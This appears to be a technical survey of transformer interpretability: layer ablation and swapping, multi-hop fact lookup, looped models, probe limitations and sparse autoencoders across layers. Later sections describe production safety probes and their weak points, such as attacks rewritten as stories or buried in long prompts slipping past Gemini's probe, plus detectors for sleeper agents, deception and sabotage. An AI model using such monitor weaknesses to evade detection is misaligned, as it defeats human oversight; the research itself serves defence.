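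## Measurements of how trained transformers spread computation over layers

An ordinary language model has no known program to compare it with, so researchers study how much its layers depend on each other by deleting a layer, swapping two layers or copying an activation from one place to another. These interventions can themselves change how the network computes.

### Deleting and swapping layers

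Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran GPT-2 and Pythia models with one layer removed or two neighbouring layers swapped. Without retraining, the altered models typically kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Changing the first layer, however, severely degraded every model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had similarly reported that removing any single layer except the first barely raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

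If swapping two layers hardly changes the model's output, they approximately satisfy the exchange condition on the text tested. This may be because neither depends much on what the other writes, or because both add almost nothing. Deleting layers helps to distinguish these cases. In the middle of the models, deleting a layer did more damage than swapping it with its neighbour, so the layers were adding something useful, most of which survived the swap.

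Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors. Later layers depend on the form of its output. If the second layer runs first, it receives input unlike anything in its training, so it has a strong read-after-write dependency on the first. In some models, swapping the last two layers was about as harmful as swapping the first two, though it left most of the GPT-2 models' predictions unchanged. The final layers contain many neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens, which presumably works best after earlier layers have produced some candidates.

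Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, extends the experiment to newer models and separates two tests. *Interchange* swaps the weights of two layers, so both still run. *Replacement* overwrites one layer with a copy of the other, so one of the two functions disappears. Interchange corresponds to reordering two instructions, while replacement checks whether two layers do the same job, as two inlined copies would. Garcia measures the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence and counts two layers as similar if it is below 0.10:

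| Model | Pairs tested | Smallest change, interchange | Smallest change, replacement | Similar pairs, interchange | Similar pairs, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 31 | 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 102 | 0.056 | 0.171 | 18 | 0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66 | 0.023 | 0.096 | 19 | 3 |

The Llama pairs are all adjacent layers, while the other pairs are up to three layers apart. In Qwen3-8B, swapping layers 25 and 26 degrades the model by 0.056, but replacing one with the other degrades it by 0.334. These two layers do different things, and their order matters little, like independent instructions that a scheduler can reorder. In Llama, most adjacent layers can replace each other, either because they do similar work or because each does little.

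Layers that can replace each other may still have very different weights. Layers 4 and 5 were the most replaceable pair in GPT-2 Medium, but averaging their weights to merge them raised perplexity by 677%. Comparing weights directly would probably miss such a match.

The difference between the two tests develops during training, as layers become harder to replace than to interchange. In Pythia-1.4B, replacement did 0.03 more damage than interchange on average in the untrained network, and 0.40 more at the end of training.

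Garcia's 31 similar pairs in Llama-3.1-8B include the first two layers. That is difficult to reconcile with how much damage swapping those layers did in the models that Lad and colleagues tested earlier. Garcia's Llama prompts were only 64 tokens long, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The averages also hide variation between prompts. For layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium, the mean change under replacement was 0.036, but the change on the worst prompt was 0.25. Losses also grew as more layers were removed. Removing one well-chosen layer from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 2.5%, removing three raised it by 10.2%, and removing five raised it by 45.4%. Small losses for single layers therefore don't mean that a model could run all its layers in any order.

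### Which layers use each other's output

Skipping a layer can also show which later layers relied on it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, did this with Llama 3.1 70B. If $u_l$ is what layer $l$ normally adds to the residual stream and $\bar{u}_l$ is what it adds when the model skips layer $s$, the relative change is

$$\frac{\lVert u_l - \bar{u}_l \rVert_2}{\lVert u_l \rVert_2}.$$

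This estimates how strongly layer $l$ depends on layer $s$, including any influence that passes through the layers between them.

Layers in the second half of the model had little effect on what later layers added, but skipping them changed the output about as much as skipping earlier layers did. The second half therefore looks like a series of nearly independent additions that gradually refine the prediction. Cross-layer superposition needs this kind of independence, but the experiment used only ten maths problems and doesn't show that any two layers build the same feature.

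Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model seems to spread the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps. This evidence is indirect, because two models could reach similar intermediate states by different operations.

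### Facts stored at two depths

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to find Texas and then use it to find Austin. This is a chain of two lookups, like `mother(mother(x))`. *MicroLens* (2026) traces these steps in the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B on 25 questions of this type that the model answers correctly.

One of its tools is the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate activation as if no layers remained. The other is a *Jacobian lens*, which first estimates how the remaining layers would transform the activation. With the Jacobian lens, the state's name became readable at the last token in an earlier layer than the capital's name in 92% of the questions. The median layer was 23 for the state and 27 for the capital.

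An intervention that replaced Texas with California at the word "Dallas" made the model answer "Sacramento". The same replacement at the last token failed, even though "Texas" was readable there. Copying the model's whole state at that position did work in later layers, so the model probably uses more than the direction that the lens reads.

The steps may not always appear in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that at the last token, the answer to a later step is often easier to decode than the answer to an earlier one, even in shallow layers. It is unclear whether these early readings affect the model's final answer.

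Small models trained from scratch give better evidence about where the facts are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts. Each fact links one entity to another, as "Dallas, state" links to "Texas". For 95% of the facts, training also included two-step questions that combined them. The other 5% appeared only on their own. The model learned all the facts, but its success on new two-step questions depended on the second one:

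| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Model that runs four layers twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined in training | Combined in training | Perfect | 100% |
| Only seen alone | Combined in training | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Combined in training | Only seen alone | Near chance | 97% |
| Only seen alone | Only seen alone | Near chance | 84% |

The ordinary model had usually found the intermediate entity by layer 5. To answer a question about a single fact, the upper layers only had to convert a finished result into an output token, and a linear map could approximate them almost perfectly. The upper layers therefore never learned to look up facts from training on single facts. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training the upper layers further on the missing facts, presented as internal states instead of tokens. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions the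 model had failed.

The first fact doesn't have this problem. A single-fact question and a two-step question begin with the same tokens, so the lower layers process those tokens identically in both. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) attributes the first step's better generalisation to this shared beginning.

The upper layers in Zhang and colleagues' model learned to use only the facts that training had required there, whereas inlined copies start out complete. This fits Johnston and Belrose's finding, described in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025), that a model often has to "learn each fact twice" for two-step recall. Writing out the intermediate answer avoids this.

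Experiments on pretrained models are consistent with this account but don't locate two copies of a fact. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers took a model's state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier one and reran the model from there. This corrected some wrong answers to two-step questions. At the last token, it worked best with states from the upper layers, where the model normally carries out the second lookup. The extra layers seem to have let the model finish the computation. The lower layers must also have been able to use states written by higher ones, at least on those questions. But the researchers looked for successes across many combinations of layers, so the result doesn't show how often a lack of depth causes such failures.

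If models run one lookup after another, longer chains of lookups should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested 20 questions for each number of steps and found no such increase. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), Curth, Lawrence and colleagues tested models on short stories about family relationships and found limited evidence of an increase. In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers became readable several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference.

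Csordás and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of an answer, while Curth and colleagues used one-token answers, which make it easier to see where a particular step happens. Even so, nobody has shown that pretrained models generally compute each step in its own set of layers.

### Later layers that compensate

Deletion experiments are easiest to interpret if the rest of the network behaves as before, but it often doesn't. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer from a language model led another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have trained later layers to compensate for missing ones.

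Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they removed single attention heads on ordinary training text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes adding back more than the head had contributed. They identified two mechanisms behind the repair.

The first, which they call anti-erasure, involves a small number of later neurons. Suppose a head raises the score of the correct token by 3, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by lowering the score by 1. Removing the head takes away the 3, but the neuron also stops subtracting 1, so the score falls by only 2.

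The second is the rescaling step before the output. Suppose the final vector has a component of 6 towards the correct token and 8 in a perpendicular direction, giving a length of 10. After scaling to length 1, the first component is 0.6. If a head supplied 3 of the 6, removing it leaves components of 3 and 8, and a length of about 8.5. Dividing by the new length gives 0.35, whereas dividing by the old length would give 0.3, so the rescaling restores about a sixth of the loss.

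Neither example requires a backup copy of the head, so compensation isn't evidence that a network stores the same function twice. But because of compensation, deleting a layer may do little harm even if the layer normally contributes a lot. Similarly, if an analyst made every speculative load in an Itanium program fail, the recovery code would repeat the work and the output would stay correct, even though the loads normally do useful work.

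Researchers can separate a component's own contribution from later components' response to its absence by holding all later components at their original values. In the first example, this gives a loss of 3 instead of 2. Deleting the head without holding later components fixed measures how well the network performs without it, which is useful for making models smaller but less useful for finding out how the intact network works.

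Measurements by Csordás and colleagues suggest that compensation can't explain everything. If later layers made up for a missing one, what they add to the residual stream would change, but it changed little in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. The final rescaling could still have hidden part of the loss there.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times. In its simplest form,

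$$x_{t+1} = x_t + F(x_t),$$

where $F$ is everything the block adds and $t$ counts the passes. The residual stream holds the state between passes. A fact stored once in the block is available on every pass, so the network can use it for both steps of a two-step question without a second copy.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) tested this by sharing weights between the first four and last four layers of an eight-layer model. The model learned to answer two-step questions about facts it had seen only on their own in training, though much more slowly than questions about the other facts. Zhang and colleagues shared weights the same way for the results in the last column of their table. On questions in ordinary language, their GPT-style model scored 79% when only the first fact had appeared in two-step questions during training and 66% when neither had.

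Sharing weights also changed how the model represented intermediate results. Zhang and colleagues compared the representation of an intermediate entity at layer 5, where the second pass begins, with that of the same entity at layer 1 when it was an input token. The cosine similarity was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one. This makes sense because the same weights have to process both representations. A probe trained on the first pass might also work on the second, although the similarity score alone doesn't establish that.

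Looping didn't bring every representation closer to its input embedding. At the end of the first pass, the intermediate entity was closer than in the ordinary model (0.68 compared with 0.35), but the relation in the second step was further away (0.31 compared with 0.41).

For larger models, the measurements depend partly on the decoding method. Huginn is a language model that repeats a block of layers and then passes the result through two final layers, called the coda. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decodes Huginn's intermediate states both with the logit lens and by running them through the coda first. The coda can decode states that the logit lens can't, but it also does some computation, so a readable result may not have been explicit in the state.

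*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) illustrates the difference with a prompt that asks models to think of a sport without naming it. In Huginn, the logit lens picked out the right word weakly, and the Jacobian lens showed it more clearly. In another model, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54 at layer 42, where the logit lens found only fragments of punctuation. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate each model's typical pattern, so the examples don't show how often each lens succeeds.

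A state that can be read from a layer may also have no effect on later computation. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which applies the logit lens after every pass, warns that these readings alone don't show that the model uses the information. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about its comparison of looped and ordinary models.

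*Inside the Loop* (2026) adds an intervention for this reason. Its models follow a chain of up to 15 links, each leading from one number to the next. After a chosen pass, the researchers replace the model's state with one from a prompt that has the same links but a different starting number, then run the remaining passes. If the state holds the current position in the chain, the model should continue from the position in the replacement state.

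Looped models may also make better use of their depth. Csordás and colleagues trained ordinary transformers and MoEUT, a model that reuses its layers, on arithmetic problems. Unlike the pretrained Llama models, all of these models used more layers for later steps, and the effect was stronger in MoEUT. But this analysis covered only four examples.

### Functions confined to a few layers

Other evidence places some functions in a narrow range of layers. Demou and colleagues cite work on "knowledge neurons", which store particular facts at identifiable layers. Lad and colleagues found an attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that combines the pieces of words split over several tokens. Early-layer heads in their models also attended mostly to nearby tokens, as one would expect if these layers assemble words and names.

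Lad and colleagues propose four stages, each covering a range of layers. The first combines tokens into words and names. The second builds features that depend on context, such as whether "bank" means a riverbank or a business. Neurons that promote particular next tokens become common from about the middle of the network and peak at roughly 85% of its depth. In the last stage, neurons that suppress tokens dominate. Curth and colleagues found a similar pattern in their family stories, where relationship words became readable about two-thirds of the way through every model.

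A network can have stages without fixing the order of every layer inside them. As with instruction scheduling, two middle layers may be able to swap places even though both have to run after the layers that assemble words. A stage can also span ten or more layers, so a function within one stage could still be too spread out for a tool that reads a single layer.

Some layers stand out from their neighbours. In GPT-2 XL, most neighbouring layers can replace each other with little degradation, but Garcia found a sharp exception at layer 13, where the degradation rose to 0.83. Csordás and colleagues also found a few pairs of layers in Llama 3.1 70B, not always close together, with strong direct effects on later tokens, which is what mechanisms like induction heads would produce. For these mechanisms, the order of the layers matters even if swapping layers has little effect in most of the network.

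Lad and colleagues acknowledge that combining results over many tokens may obscure effects on particular kinds of token. For example, if only one layer assembled rare chemical names, deleting it would barely change the average score on ordinary text.

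## What probes on single layers can and cannot show

A layerwise probe reads a network's activations without disturbing the network, unlike swapping or deleting layers. *Understanding Intermediate Layers using Linear Classifier Probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed training a separate linear classifier on every layer, and the usual procedure is still similar. A researcher collects texts with and without some property, records the activations at each layer, fits a logistic regression for each layer, and plots accuracy on new texts against depth. The researcher then takes the layer with the highest accuracy to be where the model represents the property.

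Saying that a layer "represents" a property can mean that the property is *decodable* from the layer's activations, that the layer *computed* it, or that later parts of the network *use* it from there. Probe accuracy measures only whether the property is decodable.

### A readable property may come from an earlier layer

Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained probes to read sentiment from Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. The probe classified every held-out example correctly from the input embedding, before any attention or MLP had run, and accuracy stayed at 100% through almost all of the 26 layers. The words themselves presumably indicated the sentiment, and the residual stream carried that information to later layers.

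In principle, no layer can contain more information about a text than the text does. Later layers can, however, make that information easier for a linear probe to read, and attention can move more of it to the position under study. A rise in probe accuracy across layers is therefore better evidence of computation than the peak. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) used probes on a model that controls a robot to measure how far the robot had got through its task. The probes failed up to layer 4, began to work around layers 5 and 6, and then did about equally well until a drop at the last layer, 17. The rise suggests that something relevant happens around layers 5 and 6. We can learn very little from the highest point on the plateau, and the researchers chose layer 10 because it was well inside the plateau. Even the rise is ambiguous, because a layer may only be putting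 into linear form what earlier layers had already worked out.

The layer where a probe works best also varies between models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, probed for whether a model registers that it is being tested. In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the best layer shifted from late to early as model size increased. *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* trained 128 probes on four models to distinguish 16 kinds of task, but reports only trends across early, middle and late layers because the experiment was too small to rank individual layers reliably.

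### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed through its own capacity to learn. A linear classifier on 4,096-dimensional activations can usually fit any labels on 4,000 training texts, even labels assigned by coin toss. Testing on new texts catches most such cases, but not those where the probe has memorised something that also appears in the new texts, such as individual words.

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks (2019) measure this effect. Each word receives a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can do well only by memorising words. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure as

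$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Suppose a linear probe scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control, while an MLP probe scores 97% and 90%. The MLP probe is more accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is only 7 points, compared with 35 for the linear probe. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the network. Barez and colleagues also describe a later alternative that scores a probe by how compactly it can extract the property, which penalises complicated probes directly.

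Low accuracy is inconclusive too. When one number encodes two features, a nonlinear readout can recover information that every linear probe misses.

### Removing what the probe reads

To find out whether the network uses a property, researchers have to intervene. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the direction that the probe reads and lets the network continue. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector, the new activation is

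$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w .$$

Removing the component of $h = (3, 4)$ along $w = (1, 0)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. Once this is done for every input, the probe can no longer tell inputs apart. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so researchers often repeat the step. If the network then does worse at its task, it was probably using something they removed.

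*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Elazar's work, how well a probe read a property poorly predicted how much removing that property mattered. Removal is also an imperfect test, because it may damage other information that shares the direction. If removal changes nothing, the network may have a second copy of the property, or later layers may have compensated, as they do when researchers delete attention heads.

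Removing a direction from a network's activations can also test the probe without testing the network. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) built probes that distinguish factual from hallucinated answers. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing one direction, the difference between the two classes' average activations, reduced the score from 0.928 to 0.499. This shows that the probes depended on that direction, but not whether the models did.

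### Replacing what the probe reads

Activation patching, another name for the interchange interventions behind InterpBench, replaces an activation with one from a different input. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares patching with probing at each layer of a 12-layer image model trained to count between one and ten objects. The model divides an image into patches and collects its answer at an extra position called the CLS token.

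| Position and depth | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| CLS token, middle layers | yes, above 90% | no |
| CLS token, final layers | yes | yes |
| Object patches, middle layers | weakly | yes |
| Object patches, final layers | yes, above 90% | no |

In the middle layers, a probe can already read a count from the CLS token, but later layers can still overwrite it with information from the object patches. By the final layers, a probe can read a count from the object patches, but that count no longer affects the answer. A probe may therefore read a value that the computation isn't using, just as a debugger may show a stale variable. Choosing the layer where probes work best on the object patches would mean choosing one where those patches no longer affect the answer.

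The copied patch activations didn't contain an exact count either. When Huang and Chang copied one object's activation from an image with three objects into a run on an image showing only that object, the model's answer rose from 1 to 2, never to 3. They found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all for one model and one simple task, and they call their account of how the count reaches the CLS token preliminary.

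A probe can fail even at a layer where the network uses the property. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. They then replaced the part of one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match.

| Method | Error in reading the year | Error after the swap |
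|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Swapping along the direction from the most accurate probe left the error at 13.7, the same as with no swap, so the model barely uses that direction. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, read the year less accurately, but its direction worked about as well as one trained on the swaps themselves.

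The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the direction's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $n$ the number of examples and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Take a direction with covariance 1 and variance 4, and another with covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the almost motionless direction dominates the probe. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the weights become about 0.24 and 0.01.

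Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the best results on the swaps, which gave ridge regression an advantage that a probe chosen for accuracy wouldn't have. They also measured reading errors on the same examples they used for fitting, which makes least squares look better than it would on new examples. But least squares failed in the same way on a toy transformer for which they could list every possible input, so limited data can't be the whole explanation. The directions least squares found in that transformer were almost at right angles to those trained on swaps.

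Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe that predicts whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct will treat a statement as true. They used an SAE to split the probe's direction into features, then ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both changed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only by probe weight and 1% for random ones. Some of that gap arises because the researchers used the answer's sensitivity to pick the shared features. When they chose features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%.

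### A signal spread over four layers

All of these tests examine one layer at a time. Suppose instead that four layers each contribute part of a feature. Each adds a number to the stream along the same direction, and that number averages $+\tfrac12$ for texts with the property and $-\tfrac12$ for the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If both groups are equally common and the noise is normally distributed, a probe that sees one layer's contribution does best by guessing from its sign. It is right with probability

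$$\Phi(0.5) \approx 69\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Adding all four contributions moves the averages to $+2$ and $-2$. If the noise is independent, its variances add up to 4, so the standard deviation is only 2, and accuracy rises to

$$\Phi(2/2) = \Phi(1) \approx 84\%.$$

Real layers are unlikely to have independent noise, because they process the same text and read much of the same stream. An odd phrase that misleads one layer may well mislead the next. If every pair of contributions has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the sum is $4 + 12\rho$ and accuracy is $\Phi\big(2/\sqrt{4 + 12\rho}\big)$:

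| Correlation $\rho$ | Accuracy with all four |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 74% |
| 0.9 | 70% |

A layerwise probe also normally reads the running total in the residual stream, not what one layer adds to it. If each layer's noise were independent, probes after the first, second, third and fourth layers would score 69%, 76%, 81% and 84%. The usual procedure of picking the highest-scoring layer would select the fourth, which added only a quarter of the signal. A single probe trained on all four readings would not improve on 84%, because the last reading already contains the sum. Averaging the four probes' outputs would give only 82%, since the average counts the first layer's noise four times and the last layer's once. The readings overlap, with a correlation of 0.87 between the noise after layers 3 and 4. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) skips every second layer because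 neighbouring layers often encode similar information.

Reading extra layers can still help when an unrelated feature interferes with the signal. Suppose such a feature already varies along the same direction, with a standard deviation of 3, before the four layers run. The total noise after the fourth layer is then $\sqrt{9 + 4} \approx 3.6$, and a probe there scores 71%. A probe that also reads the stream before the first of the four layers can subtract the interference and get back to 84%. Reading extra layers would also help if a later layer erased part of the signal, or if nobody knew in advance which layer to read.

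### One layer against several

Published comparisons mostly find small differences. Lee and colleagues averaged the scores of probes on five well-chosen layers. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, joined the activations of all layers into one long vector to detect unsafe answers on two datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) joined three neighbouring layers to detect when an AI agent has read text with hidden instructions in it. The scores are AUROC:

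| Task and probe | One layer | Several layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, linear | 0.952 | 0.954 |
| Unsafe answers (BeaverTails), linear | 0.965 | 0.961 |
| Unsafe answers (Toxic-chat), linear | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Unsafe answers (BeaverTails), MLP | 0.925 | 0.847 |
| Unsafe answers (Toxic-chat), MLP | 0.835 | 0.729 |
| Hidden instructions, linear | 0.964 | 0.956 |

The single-layer scores for hallucination use each model's best layer, chosen in hindsight, which was layer 14 in Llama, 16 in Mistral and 18 in Qwen. Always using the middle layer gave 0.941, so combining layers helped mostly by removing the need to find the right one. Averaging every layer gave 0.944, less than averaging the best five. A more elaborate design from *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025), which runs a small transformer over the sequence of layers, scored 0.928 in Lee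 and colleagues' tests.

The MLP probes on all layers did much worse. Bakker and Louizos had 600 training prompts per dataset, while each of these probes took 131,072 inputs (32 layers of 4,096 dimensions). They suggest that such a large input may need different regularisation, but they didn't test this.

Deception is the clearest exception. Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) combined probes from several layers in *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling*. This improved AUROC by 29% on a test about insider trading and by 78% on one where a model knowingly gives wrong answers under pressure. The combined probe scored 0.91 on the second test, which implies that the single-layer probe scored about 0.51, close to chance. Nordby and colleagues also found that the direction for deception turns gradually from layer to layer. This could happen because each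 layer adds a part in a slightly different direction, or because later layers rewrite a finished feature. *Telling FIBS* (2026) similarly uses a separate probe at each of six depths to detect sabotage.

### Probes that monitor deployed models

AI companies use probes to catch requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's system, whose first stage is a linear probe on the joined activations of all layers. They tested an earlier version on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information out of Claude Sonnet 4, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe on all layers let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse.

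This benefit looks larger than in most of the academic comparisons. One possible reason is that AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a monitor works at a single strict one, where small differences in scores can matter a lot. Anthropic also had far more training data, which makes a very long input less of a problem.

The probe needs little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. In the full system, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to a language model trained as a classifier, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to flag the exchange for refusal. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to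 the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious weakness.

Google's probes for Gemini read a single middle layer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) didn't test probes on every layer, and their largest gains came from changing how the probe combines tokens. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of cyberattack requests hidden in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted their signal. The probe they chose averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, and it missed 3%. So for detecting a short request in a long prompt, how a probe combines tokens can matter more than which layers it reads. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) also focuses on the token sequence, and replaces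 the linear readout with a small recurrent network.

None of these monitors shows where the model computed anything, which is acceptable for their purpose. Barez and colleagues make this argument about "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A linear detector distinguished triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. A safety filter needs the information to be present and readable, whether or not the model uses it in that form. The learned detector for inlined library calls had the same limited use, since it could detect that a function contained `strcpy` without locating the lines.

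The defence holds only while the signal stays reliable. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when asked to classify them. A direction that the model doesn't use may be especially fragile, because further training could change it without affecting the model's behaviour.

Updating a model can also make its probes less reliable. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts in Qwen2.5-3B, then fine-tuned the model on 256 or 512 examples of refusals and left the probes unchanged. Ordinary single-layer probes lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale. Probes that describe each activation by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples lost about 7 points when they read one layer and 3 to 4 when they read six.

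## Sparse autoencoders trained one layer at a time

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find properties that nobody thought to test for. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer. Each SAE therefore has its own feature numbering, and training doesn't link feature 512 at layer 10 to the feature at layer 11 that represents the same property.

### Thirteen features where three would do

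Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical example. Features 1 and 2 are already in the residual stream at layer $L$. The MLPs in layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into feature 3, which is active when both of the others are. All three are still present at layer $L+4$. Separate SAEs would find:

| Layer | Features in its dictionary |
|---|---|
| $L$ | 1, 2 |
| $L+1$ | 1, 2 |
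| $L+2$ | 1, 2, 3 |
| $L+3$ | 1, 2, 3 |
| $L+4$ | 1, 2, 3 |

That makes 13 features for three properties. If we link each feature to its causes one layer earlier, we get 14 links. Ten of them show only that a feature persists from one layer to the next. The other four link features 1 and 2 to feature 3, once for each MLP that helps build it. Three features and two links would be enough. A decompiler would create the same clutter if it renamed every variable after every instruction, even when the instruction didn't change the variable.

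Gradual construction is harder to detect than persistence. Suppose each of the two MLPs adds 1 along feature 3's direction. The feature's activation is then 1 in the SAE at $L+2$ and 2 in the SAE at $L+3$. These activations would be the same whether layer $L+3$ computed half of the feature from features 1 and 2 or amplified a feature that was already complete.

The amount of duplication in real models varies. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.3. In GPT-2 Small, 87% of first-layer features had no match in the second layer, but only 16% of second-layer features had no match in the third. In the later layers of Gemma-2-2B, fewer than 5% had no match. In a model of gene activity in single cells, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological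 knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found that only 2% to 3% of features matched one in the next layer. This could mean that the layers represent different things, but comparing directions also misses any feature that keeps its meaning while its direction changes.

### Matching features afterwards

One remedy is to leave the dictionaries as they are and work out which features correspond. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, pair the features of layers $A$ and $B$ one to one. In terms of the decoder directions $d$, they look for the pairing $\pi$ that minimises

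$$\sum_i \big\lVert d_i^{(A)} - d_{\pi(i)}^{(B)} \big\rVert^2 .$$

They first multiply each direction by the threshold at which its feature activates. Activations grow with depth, so the same feature would otherwise have different scales at different layers.

In Gemma-2-2B, matched features kept a similar meaning for about five layers, according to a language model that compared their descriptions. Before layer 10, the language model classed almost no pairs as having the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the SAEs, whose average number of active features fell from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3, then rose to 125 at layer 4. Matching improved when they chose SAEs with more similar averages.

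One-to-one pairing also fails if one dictionary splits a feature that another keeps whole. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure how similarly two features activate by

$$\rho = \frac{\overline{uv}}{\sqrt{\overline{u^2}\cdot\overline{v^2}}},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the two activations and a bar means the average over all tokens. Suppose one SAE has a single "French" feature and another has four, each active on a quarter of the French text. All five could have exactly the same direction, but $\rho$ between the single feature and each of the four is only $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the two measures can disagree completely. Two features can have the same direction and never be active together, or have directions at right angles and always be active together.

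*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky et al., 2025) also compares each feature with the outputs of its own layer's MLP and attention. If a feature resembles one in the previous residual stream but nothing in the layer's outputs, the stream probably carried it over. If it resembles only something in the outputs, the layer probably created it. If it resembles both, it was probably already there and the layer modified it. These labels provide some of the information that separate dictionaries lack, though "modified" could still mean amplification or joint construction.

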